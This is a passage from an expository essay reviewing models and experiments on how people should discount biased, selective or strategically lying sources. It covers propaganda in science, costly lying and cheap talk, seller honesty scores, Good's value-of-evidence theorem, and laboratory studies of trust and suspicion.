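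Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model the selective sharing of real results. Scientists test treatment B, which is slightly better than A, and share their results honestly with one another. Policy makers run no tests, start out doubting B, listen to some of the scientists, and take everything they hear at face value. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers only those in which B did badly. Under many settings, the scientists all became more than 99 percent sure that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

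Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. In one of their cases, B works 55 percent of the time, the rival hypothesis is that it works 45 percent of the time, and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients per round. An average study provides 0.29 bits of evidence for the truth. But by chance, 26 percent of studies will have fewer than five successes, and these provide an average of 0.88 bits against the truth. The propagandist can send out about five of these misleading studies per round, which together provide 4.6 bits against the truth. To end up believing the truth, a policy maker needs to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

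Part of the problem is that she counts some studies twice, once when the scientist reports them and again when the propagandist does. If she could recognise the repeats, listening to nine scientists would be enough. Removing the double counting also weakened the propagandist in the simulations, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists.

More studies do not necessarily help the policy maker. If the number of scientists rises from 20 to 50 and she still listens to only ten, she hears of no more good studies, while the propagandist has two and a half times as many misleading ones to choose from. Larger studies help because they mislead less often. With 100 patients each, only 13 percent would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of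 many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them.

They also consider a propagandist who runs honest experiments and publishes only the ones that suit him. His best strategy is to make each experiment as small as possible. If he treats 1,000 patients in a single study, it will almost certainly show that B is better, and he will have nothing to publish. If he calls each patient a separate study, he can publish the 450 or so in which B failed and leave out the rest. Passing on other people's work is often even more effective, cheaper and less risky, because a large scientific community produces many misleading results by chance.

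Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. When a reporter shared one study for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the studies in favour of B were stronger on average. But they moved much more slowly than if the reporter had picked two studies at random.

A policy maker using Holman and Bruner's rule would have trouble catching this propagandist. If she expects 5.5 successes in ten and he reports a study with four, the result is less than one standard error from what she expected, so she trusts him more. She could catch him only by looking at his reports together and noticing that he never passes on a successful study. Even then, giving all his reports less weight would waste the information they contain.

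### Manheim's suggestion

Weatherall and colleagues mention that policy makers could also defend themselves by changing how they update, to allow for the possibility that some evidence is exaggerated, filtered or otherwise meant to mislead. They thank David Manheim for emphasising this in a 2018 comment on their paper, and consider it close to what Holman and Bruner propose. They give no formula for it. They also warn that reasonable-looking rules of this kind can split a community permanently, as in the model where scientists distrust people with different beliefs, and call for more work on when such rules would help.

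The two ideas are related, but a receiver who models the filter can also learn from what is missing, as with the source that reported every head and no tails. Suppose a policy maker knows that 20 scientists each tested B on ten patients, and that the propagandist passes on every study with fewer than five successes and no others. He sends her five studies, three with four successes and two with three. At face value, they are evidence of about 17 to 1 that B is worse. But the 15 missing studies must each have had at least five successes, which favours B by nearly 400 to 1, so the evidence as a whole favours B by about 24 to 1.

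As in the earlier examples, she has to know how many studies there were. If there were only 12, the seven he left out would just cancel the five he sent. The trust rule doesn't require the total, so it may still be the better choice when she has no idea what the source is leaving out.

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates how hard it can be to model a source that is trying to deceive. It discusses how automated systems that interact with one another can fail, including through false and filtered inputs. The main example is poker, where a bet is evidence about a player's cards. Opponents should update on the bet, but they must also allow for the possibility that the player chose it to mislead them.

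A player who always raises with a strong hand and bluffs with a third of his weak ones is much like the biased news source from earlier sections. His raise favours a strong hand by 3 to 1, and if he doesn't raise, his hand must be weak. Good players prevent this second inference by sometimes betting low on a strong hand to draw others in, called slow play. A player's opponents must then also estimate how often he does this, while he makes the same estimates about them.

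The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. In two-player Texas Hold'em, there are about 2.8 trillion possible combinations of cards even without betting. With betting, even a simplified version of the two-player game has a complexity on the order of 10^18. Manheim notes that real systems therefore use approximate models of their opponents, and that many leave opponents out altogether, either by treating their behaviour as noise or by assuming that nobody is hostile. An opponent can exploit any such simplification. The policy maker's calculation above was short only because she knew the one fixed rule that the propagandist followed.

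### The arms race

Sources with money at stake don't keep to one reporting rule for long. Holman's doctoral dissertation, *The Fundamental Antagonism*, describes medical research as an asymmetric arms race between a side that wants medical practice to follow good evidence and a side with mainly commercial motives. Each side adjusts to what the other does.

Drug marketing provides an example. In the DES years, companies influenced doctors through salesmen, advertisements and reference books. The evidence-based medicine movement later urged doctors to rely on published research instead, especially randomised trials. As Holman and Bruner describe, companies responded by spending a growing share of their marketing budgets on trials designed to favour their products. One review covered 56 manufacturer-funded trials of arthritis drugs, and every trial reported that the funder's drug was at least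 as good as its competitor. A doctor who ignored salesmen and relied on trials would still have been influenced by the companies.

Holman argues that a more rigorous method is not always more reliable. A randomised trial is more rigorous than a doctor's impressions, but a company can choose what the trial compares and what it measures. Holman concludes that policies should aim above all for robustness, meaning resistance to manipulation, and that the search for a perfect experimental design or pattern of inference is hopeless, because manipulators will always respond. In *Self-Correction in Science*, a later conference paper, Bruner and Holman are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that science can correct its own errors, provided that researchers are committed to seeking the truth and keep developing new methods of inference.

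Their own trust rule is only partly robust by this standard. It limits how much a company can exaggerate, which is an improvement on taking its reports at face value. But a company that knew the rule could keep its bias just below the level at which it starts to lose trust, and it could raise that level by reporting smaller trials. With 500 patients per report, it can add about 4 points before its reports lower trust in it more than they raise it. If it split each report into ten, it could add nearly 14.

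## When the source adapts to being discounted

A discount that is correct when a receiver adopts it can soon become wrong, because the source may change how it reports once it knows about the discount.

Suppose a stock analyst wants her clients to value a share at $6 more than it is worth, because her bank does business with the company that issued it. The clients believe her at first, so she adds $6 to her honest estimate. When they find out and start subtracting $6, she adds $12. They subtract $12, and she adds $18. Each discount fits the forecasts they have already seen but is $6 too small for the next one. The arms race Holman describes in medicine follows the same pattern, with new methods of persuasion instead of bigger numbers.

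The escalation can end in two ways. Lying may become so harmful to the analyst that she stops raising her forecasts, and the clients can then work out what she really thinks. Or the forecasts may lose most of their connection with the share's value.

### Inflation that fools nobody

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study sources for whom lying has a cost, such as a legal penalty, the work of faking evidence or a bad conscience. In one of their examples, the source tries to make this total as small as possible:

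(belief − truth − b)² + k × (claim − truth)².

The analyst wants the clients' belief to be b above the truth, and k sets the penalty for lying. If the clients subtract D from every forecast, the analyst does best to inflate by (D + b)/(1 + k).

With b at $6 and k at 1/2, she starts by adding $4. If the clients subtract $4, she adds $6.67, then $8.44, then $9.63. The steps keep shrinking, and the inflation settles at b/k, which is $12. She then forecasts $66 for a share worth $54, and the clients correctly read this as $54. A slightly higher forecast would move their belief in the direction she wants, but the extra cost of the bigger lie would cancel the gain. (If the scale has a lowest value, a source at the very bottom tells the truth, and the inflation rises towards b/k further up.)

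The analyst gains nothing by lying. By the formula, she loses 36 because the clients know the truth and another 72 from lying. If she could convince everyone that she had stopped lying, she would lose only the 36. But if she simply stopped, the clients would go on subtracting $12 and value the share at $42, and her loss would be 324. A smaller penalty for lying would leave her worse off, because halving k would double the inflation to $24 and raise her loss from lying to 144.

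*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. The analyst's forecasts are all lies, but none of them deceives a client who knows b and k.

The outcome changes if some clients believe every word. Suppose the analyst faces no penalty for lying, a share α of her clients are naive, and she cares about her clients' average belief. The sophisticated clients decode whatever she says, so she can raise the average by b only by raising the naive clients' belief by b/α. If b is $6, she adds $12 to her forecast when half her clients are naive and $60 when a tenth are. Her forecasts therefore mislead the remaining naive clients more as others learn to discount them.

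In this version the analyst always gets the average belief she wants, however few naive clients there are. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for laws that separate a bank's research from its investment business. If all clients were sophisticated, the bank itself would want to remove the conflict of interest, because the bias would only make its advice less credible. Naive clients give the bank a reason to keep the conflict, and the law would protect those clients without affecting anyone else.

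### When the inflation cannot be decoded

A share price has no upper limit, so the analyst can always add another $12. Many scales do have an upper limit, and Kartik (2008) proves in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that on these scales receivers can't work out the truth from every claim, however much sources lose by lying, because sources whose true value is near the top can't exaggerate enough.

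Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, b is 6 points and k is again 1/2. In Kartik's equilibrium, sources with a true value below about 85 inflate it by up to 12 points, and the receiver can work out the true value exactly from the claim. Sources above about 85 all claim 100, so a receiver who hears "100" can only estimate the middle of that range, about 93. If sources lose more by lying, this group shrinks and the other claims move closer to the truth. If they lose less, more sources claim 100.

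Being vague does not help the source. In an extension of the model for sources that always want to seem as good as possible, Kartik lets them claim a range, such as "between 40 and 70". The receiver treats this as a claim of 40, and then discounts the 40.

If a source can lie without penalty and no receiver is naive, its messages are what economists call cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. Receivers then cannot recover the exact truth, even in the middle of the scale. If they could translate every number back into the truth, a source would send whichever number they translate as 60 when the truth was 54.

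The source can still convey some information if its messages are coarse enough. With a bias of 6 points on the same scale, the most informative equilibrium has three messages, which mean roughly "0 to 9", "9 to 43" and "43 to 100". A source right on the border at 43 would like the receiver to believe 49. The receiver's estimates for the upper two messages are 26 and 71, and 49 is about midway between them, so the source has no reason to prefer either. The wording is arbitrary, so three colours would work as well. Once the bias reaches 25 points, cheap talk can convey no information. Doublespeak, described in an earlier section, also relies on lies that the source can tell without penalty.

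The table compares the receiver's typical error (root mean square) under four arrangements, all with a bias of 6 points.

| Arrangement | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The receiver ignores the source | 29 points |
| Cheap talk with three messages | 14 points |
| The receiver lets the source decide | 6 points |
| Costly lying (k = 1/2) | 1.6 points |

If this source could offer only cheap talk, the receiver would therefore do better to let it make the decision and accept the bias. Kartik finds that costly lying reverses this. In calculations for this kind of example, when k is at least 1/4, the receiver does better to listen and discount than to hand over the decision, whatever the size of the bias.

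To decode a claim, the receiver must also know b and k. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with a model by Blanes in which the source may be honest. In that model, a higher claim makes the receiver more suspicious, and he can decode claims only up to a certain level. Kartik and colleagues also discuss a model by Morgan and Stocken in which an analyst may or may not be biased. There, receivers cannot always recover the truth, even if the scale is unlimited.

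### Competing sources in the laboratory

In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) tested how people exaggerate when they compete. Two sources saw the true state on a number line and simultaneously sent messages about it to a receiver. Each source had private preferences about what the receiver should do, so the receiver could not know how far either wanted to push her. There were many possible states, messages and actions.

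The equilibrium predictions did badly. The sources consistently exaggerated, but their messages conveyed more information than theory predicted. Over time, the exaggeration grew and communication unravelled. (In Milgrom's disclosure model, unravelling brings all the information out. Here it means that the messages stopped being informative.)

This resembles the analyst's escalating forecasts, but the sources were less calculating than she is. Minozzi and Woon found that models in which players think a few steps ahead, or learn from what others have done, explained only part of the behaviour. The sources seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but they exaggerated too little and responded too weakly to their own information and to their opponents' past messages. The experiment is good evidence that exaggeration can grow until communication fails, but weaker evidence that sources work out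 how much they will be discounted and exaggerate more to compensate.

An aversion to lying does not seem to prevent this. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) described the task in political language to some participants and in neutral language to others, expecting the wording to affect how much they minded lying. By the last round, everyone had settled into persistent exaggeration. In the formula, competition had gradually removed whatever part of k came from an aversion to lying.

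Communication held up better when the sources spoke in turn. Minozzi and Woon (2019) varied the number of sources and the size and direction of their biases. Receivers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the two were biased in the same direction. But receivers recognised the exaggeration, adjusted for it and extracted more information than theory predicted. The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't tell from comparing them why communication failed in only one.

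Competition can also increase exaggeration without misleading anyone. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues ran an experiment in which players promised money to receivers who trusted them. Competition raised the promises but didn't change how much players handed over, how much receivers expected or how willing receivers were to take part, because everyone had adjusted to what the larger promises meant. Competing through exaggeration can still be wasteful. In *Welfare in Experimental News Markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2022) made misreporting costly for two sources with opposing interests and found that competing sources spent more on distortion than they gained from it.

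Some of the exaggeration may come from the design of these experiments. Most allow only numbers as messages, which may encourage participants to exaggerate when they otherwise wouldn't (Minozzi and Woon, 2024, *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*).

### A seller with a score to protect

A source that reports repeatedly also has a reputation to consider. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) model a seller of refurbished phones on a website that publishes a score for the seller's honesty. The seller always describes good phones accurately but may call bad ones excellent. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad and falls when somebody catches a lie. Undetected lies leave it unchanged, so the score is too high.

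Suppose the seller has 100 phones, of which 70 are bad. It lies about 35 of the bad ones, and buyers or inspectors catch 30 percent of lies. The record then contains 35 honest admissions and about 10.5 lies, so the score settles at 77 percent, although the seller is honest about only half of its bad phones. In general, a seller who lies at rate u, with a detection probability of γ, ends up with a score of

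(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

Face-value buyers treat the score as the seller's true rate of honesty. Buyers who know γ can solve the formula for u and correct for the undetected lies. The table shows how many phones the seller sells in the long run. It assumes that 30 percent of phones are good, that γ is 0.3, and that the share of buyers who accept an "excellent" phone equals the probability they give that it is good.

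| Seller's behaviour | Phones called excellent | Sold to face-value buyers | Sold to buyers who correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lies about half the bad phones | 65 | 42 | 30 |
| Always lies | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The seller's best strategy against buyers who take it at face value is to lie half the time, which raises sales by 41 percent. This gain disappears if buyers correct for undetected lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also prove that, if the score changes slowly, the seller can't do better with a more elaborate strategy, such as building up a high score and then exploiting it. In their simulations, such cycles did benefit the seller when demand was seasonal.

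Whether complete honesty is the best policy depends on what buyers have at stake. Let M be what a typical buyer gains by taking a good phone, divided by what he loses by taking a bad one. The table assumes M is 1. Honesty is best against buyers who correct when M is below 1, but against face-value buyers only when M is no more than γ. If γ is 0.3, a bad phone would have to hurt a face-value buyer more than three times as much as a good one helps him.

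Correcting for bias does not always make the source more honest. If M is 2, buyers are willing to gamble, and a seller facing buyers who correct does best to call every phone excellent. If buyers took its ratings at face value, the seller would lie about only 69 percent of the bad phones, because lying more would put its flattering score at risk. Buyers who correct know that the "excellent" rating is uninformative, but 46 percent of them still buy.

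This correction works even if the seller changes how often it lies, because buyers infer the lying rate from the score. But they still assume the detection rate. If the seller learned to hide its lies so well that people caught only a tenth of them, it could lie half the time and still score 91 percent. Buyers who still assumed a detection rate of 30 percent would conclude that it lied a quarter of the time.

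### Can free evidence do harm?

If a source can exploit a discount, a receiver might do better to ignore the source altogether. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person always does at least as well, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In symbols,

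Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a).

The sum is over the possible pieces of evidence e, each maximum is over the available actions a, and EU is expected utility. The result holds because a receiver who looks at the evidence can still do whatever he would have done without it, and he will change his mind only when the evidence makes another action seem better. If there is any chance of that, the evidence has positive value.

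The theorem assumes that the receiver has exact probabilities, maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that getting the evidence involves nothing he minds, and that his choice to look affects neither the facts his decision depends on nor what evidence there is to see. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* examines the proof's presuppositions and argues that its conclusion is false as a general claim.

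The theorem also calculates expected value with the receiver's own probabilities, so it guarantees him good results on average only if his model of the source is right. In an earlier section, a receiver wrongly assumed that an honest news source altered half of its unfavourable signals. He became certain of a falsehood and would have been better off not listening.

### A test that helps only one side

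*Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper, describes a case in which the theorem holds but is little comfort to the receiver. Every week, a company called BigFarm asks a judge to award it a small farm's land. Both sides know that 30 percent of these claims are valid, and the judge rules for BigFarm if she is at least 50 percent sure that the claim is valid. BigFarm offers to run a test that always comes out positive if the claim is valid, and comes out positive with probability 3/7 if it isn't. BigFarm discloses these probabilities in advance and reports every result truthfully.

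After a positive result, the judge is exactly 50 percent sure that the claim is valid and rules for BigFarm. After a negative one, she knows that the claim is invalid. The test is positive 60 percent of the time, so BigFarm wins twice as many cases as it should. Without the test, she would reject every claim and be right in 70 percent of cases. She is right just as often with the test, but in every hundred cases she now makes 30 wrongful awards instead of 30 wrongful refusals.

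The judge's beliefs become more accurate, with the average squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.15. But her decisions don't improve, because BigFarm chose the test to push her just over the threshold as often as possible.

By Good's theorem, the judge has no reason either to refuse the test or to welcome it. *Exploitative informing* suggests ways to justify refusing. One is to count manipulation or unfairness as a bad outcome in itself, so that the evidence is no longer free. People reason like this when they reject a small share of $10 because the person dividing it is keeping nearly everything. Another way is to deny that expected utility settles what a person may do. Neither argument shows that the test makes the judge's verdicts worse.

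### Excluding what is easy to manipulate

The verdicts do get worse if the judge is wrong about the test. Suppose BigFarm secretly changes it so that 80 percent of invalid claims test positive, and she still assumes the rate is 3/7. She will be right in only 44 percent of cases. If BigFarm makes the test positive every time, she will be right in 30 percent. If she ignored the test, she would be right in 70 percent.

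Courts and careful investors exclude some kinds of information for this reason. If someone presents evidence only because they think it will mislead a jury, a jury that tries to weigh it may end up with less accurate beliefs than one that never hears it. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, business writers praised the company as innovative. It may well have been, but knowing this did little to help investors judge whether the shares were worth buying, and it drew their attention away from the risks. An investor who relied on the financial statements instead had a better chance of avoiding a bad investment.

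The argument for exclusion assumes that the receiver has the wrong model of the source. A Bayesian might reply that the judge should include her doubts in the model. If she thinks it equally likely that 3/7 or 80 percent of invalid claims test positive, a positive result leaves her only 41 percent sure that the claim is valid, so she reaches the same verdict as she would by ignoring the test and rejects it. But this works only if she has thought of how BigFarm might have changed the test. A rule of exclusion protects her against tricks she hasn't thought of, but it also discards some good evidence.

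A sensible rule is to admit evidence that is hard to manipulate or that comes from someone with little reason to manipulate it. This often means claims that can get the source into trouble if false, such as audited accounts. In Kartik's terms, the rule favours sources with a high cost of lying, whose exaggerations are small and easier to decode.

A receiver may also have no idea how often the source misleads. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, on plausible accounts of how they should make decisions. Suppose the judge thinks any share of the invalid claims, from none to all, might test positive, and can't say which shares are more likely. After a positive result, the probability that the claim is valid could be anything from 30 to 100 percent.

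If she always chooses the action with the better worst case, she will now rule for BigFarm, since that ruling has at least a 30 percent chance of being right and the opposite ruling might have none. But before the test, the worst case for this plan is a 30 percent chance of being right, while never hearing the result guarantees her a 70 percent chance. By her own standard, she should pay to avoid the evidence. The premise that she has exact probabilities fails here.

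### Committing not to listen

Refusing evidence can also improve what the source provides. Suppose the judge announces that she will ignore any test that leaves her less than 90 percent sure, and BigFarm believes her. BigFarm can now win only with a much better test, one that is positive for no more than about 5 percent of invalid claims. It will still want to run this test, because it will win a third of its cases instead of none. The judge will be right almost 97 percent of the time.

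This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem takes the available evidence as given, while here the evidence depends on what the judge is willing to hear. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* reaches a related conclusion about a decision-maker who relies on interested parties. These parties can disclose facts selectively, and reporting is costly for them, so they typically don't reveal everything. The decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

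Such a commitment is hard to keep. If BigFarm runs a weaker test anyway and the result leaves the judge 60 percent sure, ruling for BigFarm is the better decision in that case. If BigFarm expects her to give in, it has no reason to improve the test. She needs a rule that she can't waive once she has seen the evidence.

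## Do people learn to discount biased sources?

In experiments, people usually correct for a source's bias, but by too little. They do best when someone tells them the truth after each report, which often doesn't happen in ordinary life.

### Learning a source's habits

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 American adults to imagine they lived on an alien planet and had to choose between a blue policy and a green one. In each round, the two policies were equally likely to be the better one, and a news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed blue. Participants stated how confident they were in each policy and then learned which was better. Each participant saw four stations, for 28 rounds each. They knew some stations might be unhelpful or biased, but had to work out which.

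Each expert endorsed the better policy 75 percent of the time at the helpful station, 50 percent at the random station and 25 percent at the lying station. A participant who reversed the liars' advice could therefore learn as much from them as from the helpful experts. The slanted station's experts endorsed blue 90 percent of the time when blue was better and 50 percent of the time when green was better. The table gives the correct odds on blue for someone who knew these figures.

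| Experts endorsing blue | Helpful | Random | Lying | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 243 to 1 | Even | 1 to 243 | 19 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 27 to 1 | Even | 1 to 27 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 to 1 | Even | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 to 3 | Even | 3 to 1 | 1 to 39 |

After the 28 rounds with each station, participants judged every possible number of endorsements without being told the answers. On average, they followed the helpful station's advice, gave little weight to the random station's and reversed the lying station's. In the first rounds with the lying station, they had done no better than chance, but by the last rounds they were almost as accurate as with the helpful one.

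The slant was harder to learn. When three of the slanted station's experts endorsed blue, participants were on average almost undecided, although the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of green. Only a few participants seem to have noticed the slant.

One reason may be that one number, the share of correct endorsements, fully describes each of the other stations, while the slanted station requires two. The slanted station's experts were right 70 percent of the time overall. Someone who tracked only that figure would have taken the station for a slightly worse version of the helpful one, and participants did rate it as fairly trustworthy.

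In a second experiment, with 111 people, Schulz and colleagues replaced the answers with the votes of an independent council of five experts, shown after each report. Participants knew that each expert was right 75 percent of the time. The majority of such a council is right about 90 percent of the time, and an ideal learner would have done nearly as well with the votes as with the answers.

The participants did noticeably worse. At first they believed the lying station often enough to score below chance, and over the 28 rounds they learned to ignore its advice more than to reverse it. They still gave some weight to the random station. On average, they showed no significant sign of noticing the slant.

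Participants also started out trusting. Schulz and colleagues estimated from the answers that participants initially expected a station's experts to be right about 60 percent of the time in the first experiment and 68 percent in the second. This initial trust is sensible if most sources are honest, but it takes evidence to overcome. Participants in the first experiment learned good and bad things about a station at about the same speed, contrary to the common view that trust is hard to build and easy to lose.

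The task was made artificial so that participants could not rely on their opinions of real newspapers. Their performance was not clearly related to their answers about trust and news habits, so it may be a poor guide to how they deal with real news.

### Correcting a bias of three dollars

A fixed error in dollars should be easier to correct than the slanted station's effect on how often its experts endorsed blue, because the receiver only has to add or subtract. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people run an imaginary art gallery and repeatedly choose which of two paintings to sell, while art agencies estimated the sale prices. Favourable agencies overestimated by $3 on average, unfavourable ones underestimated by $3, and neutral ones were right on average. Each type's estimates also varied randomly around its average, with a standard deviation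 of $3.

Participants worked with six pairs of agencies, one pair at a time. For the first 24 choices with each pair, they saw each painting's real price and then the agency's estimate. For the next 48, they saw only the estimates, although their pay still depended on the real prices.

To measure how much people corrected the estimates, the researchers fitted their choices to a model in which each estimate changes the value that a participant assigns to a painting:

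change in value = α × (estimate − correction − current value).

The learning rate α is how far a participant moves towards each corrected estimate. Compared with how they treated neutral agencies' estimates, participants subtracted about $1.90 from favourable estimates and added about $0.95 to unfavourable ones, when they should have subtracted or added $3. The difference between $1.90 and $0.95 could easily be due to chance.

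The learning rate was about the same for all three kinds of agency. Participants therefore seem to have tried to correct for the bias instead of just paying less attention to biased agencies. This is a better strategy than Holman and Bruner's trust rule, which can only change the weight of a source's data.

When Vidal-Perez and colleagues asked which way each agency leaned, participants were right about 70 percent of the time for biased agencies and 62 percent for neutral ones, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They became less accurate after the 48 choices without real prices. They also tended to think a neutral agency was biased in the opposite direction from the other agency in its pair.

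Under-correction could explain this. Someone who subtracts too little from a favourable agency's estimates will overvalue the paintings, so a neutral agency's estimates will seem too low. Hu and colleagues' model of news outlets, described earlier, predicts the same mistake.

Participants chose the more valuable painting 65 percent of the time overall, but they did 6.5 percentage points worse when they could see the real prices, apparently because they were concentrating on the agencies. In simulations, ignoring the biases and concentrating on the paintings led to the right choice about 2 percentage points more often overall.

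Participants gained little by correcting the estimates, because an agency's bias applied equally to every painting and so rarely changed which one looked best. Vidal-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have realised this. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about people who need an accurate figure, such as someone setting the price of a house.

### When people know what the source wants

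A receiver with no record to learn from may still know what a source stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, tested how 626 Americans use this knowledge. Some imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. They rated how good the card was likely to be for each of the 16 combinations. Others judged similar recommendations about houses or medicines.

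In the researchers' model, the speaker tries to maximise

λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own reward,

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The listener works backwards from the recommendation. A selfish stranger with a $1,000 bonus at stake would recommend even a bad card, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the card is good. Someone with λ close to 1 would recommend it only if it was.

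Participants reasoned much as the model predicted. A larger bonus lowered their opinion of the card, but less so when the speaker cared about them. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings in the 16 cases was at least 0.94 for cards, houses and medicines. But a simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence, predicted the ratings about equally well.

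The researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people to separate the two explanations. This time the speaker and the listener gained together, for example by splitting the referral bonus. A larger bonus now raised participants' opinion of the card, which the model predicts but the subtraction rule does not.

People therefore don't distrust every paid recommendation. It is harder to say whether they discount by the right amount, because the cards were imaginary and the researchers fitted parts of the model to participants' answers. Each participant also saw the same recommendation with four different bonuses, which made the incentive hard to overlook, whereas real salespeople seldom mention their commission.

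### Weak arguments that backfire

A clever arguer would give a strong argument if he had one, so a weak argument from him can be evidence against his claim. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) used a game called the Stick Contest to test whether people draw this conclusion.

A judge has to decide whether the average length of five sticks is more or less than 5 inches. Each stick is between 1 and 9 inches long. The judge cannot see them, but two contestants can, and each may show the judge one stick. One contestant wins if the judge decides on "longer" and the other if the judge decides on "shorter". The judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

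Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, and all lengths were equally likely beforehand. A judge who treats it as a randomly chosen stick should raise the probability of "longer" from 50 to 58 percent. A judge who assumes it is the longest of the five can infer that the other four are shorter, and should lower the probability to about 4 percent. On that assumption, a 7-inch stick lowers it to 29 percent, while an 8-inch stick raises it to 59 percent and a 9-inch stick to 80 percent.

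Barnett and colleagues use a model that also covers judges who fall between these two. The probability that the contestant shows a particular stick is proportional to

(probability of "longer" given that stick at face value)^β.

If β is 0, the contestant picks a stick at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the contestant picks the longest one. The judge applies Bayes' rule with this as the reporting rule.

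In the experiment, 723 people first said which stick they thought a contestant would show if the five lengths were 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence, and the rest expected something weaker. All of them then acted as judges and gave their verdict on a scale where 50 was neutral.

The key test was a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint. Participants who had expected the strongest evidence moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7, while the others stayed at 50.1.

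One alternative explanation for the weak evidence effect is that people compare an argument with a minimum acceptable standard and count it against the claim if it falls short. This can produce the effect, but doesn't explain why it would depend on what someone expects of the speaker. The difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence for Barnett and colleagues' account than the overall fit of their model, which was only slightly better than this alternative's. But they measured people's expectations without changing them, so some other difference between the groups, such as motivation, could explain the result.

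The effect was also smaller than full suspicion would justify. A judge who was certain that a 6-inch stick was the contestant's longest should have answered about 4, but participants answered about 35. A β of 2.26 fits their answers best, and at that value a contestant with a 9-inch and a 6-inch stick would be only about twice as likely to show the 9-inch one. Participants may have doubted that contestants would always show their best stick, or they may have corrected for only part of the selection. They judged only one stick and were not told the answer afterwards, so they had no chance to learn from experience.

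### Lies and honest mistakes

A false report may be a lie or an honest mistake, and the receiver may have to judge how likely each is. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) gave 180 people a detective problem of this kind. There is a 10 percent chance that a suspect is the mob's hitman, and two police inspectors report on whether he is. If the inspectors are honest, each is right 95 percent of the time. But there is a 10 percent chance that both work for the mob, in which case they know the truth and always lie.

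The researchers gave participants all these figures. The table shows the correct probabilities once the inspectors have reported, and how many participants recognised whether the chance of deceit had gone up or down. With three possible answers (up, down or the same), guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Inspectors' reports | Chance he is the hitman | Chance they are lying | Participants right about the change in the chance of lying |
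|---|---|---|---|
| Both say he is the hitman | 47% | 52% | 28% |
| Both say he is not | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10% |
| They disagree | 10% | 0% | 31% |

If both inspectors say that the suspect is not the hitman, suspicion of them should fall, because honest inspectors would usually say this. Participants instead became more suspicious on average. If both say that he is the hitman, suspicion should rise steeply, because two honest inspectors would both misidentify an innocent man only once in 400 cases. Participants did become more suspicious, but not by enough.

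When the inspectors disagreed, participants should have ruled out deceit, since two lying inspectors who knew the truth would have told the same lie. Participants still put the chance of deceit at 25 percent on average. They seem to have reacted to the possibility of corruption without working out what corrupt inspectors would say.

Participants whose inspectors had agreed did much better after hearing from an independent forensic expert. Between 56 and 90 percent, depending on the question and the reports, now recognised which way the probability had changed. In the group where both inspectors had cleared the suspect and the expert agreed, the share who were right about the change in the chance of deceit rose from 3 to 56 percent.

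The expert's report may also have made the question easier, because participants could get the direction right just by noticing whether she agreed with the inspectors. Their numerical estimates were still mostly wrong. Pilditch and colleagues advise investigators to be cautious about judging a possible deceiver until they have independent evidence.

### Evidence that people do not see

In Milgrom's theory of disclosure, buyers assume the worst when a seller keeps quiet. But *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which receivers were not sceptical enough when sources kept quiet, which gave sources a reason to hide bad news.

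Farina and colleagues then studied sources that can choose which evidence to show. In their experiment, the source knew the true state, had N pieces of evidence about it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver knew N and K and tried to guess the state, while the source wanted the guess to be as high as possible. K was 1 or 3, and N was 10, 50 or equal to K.

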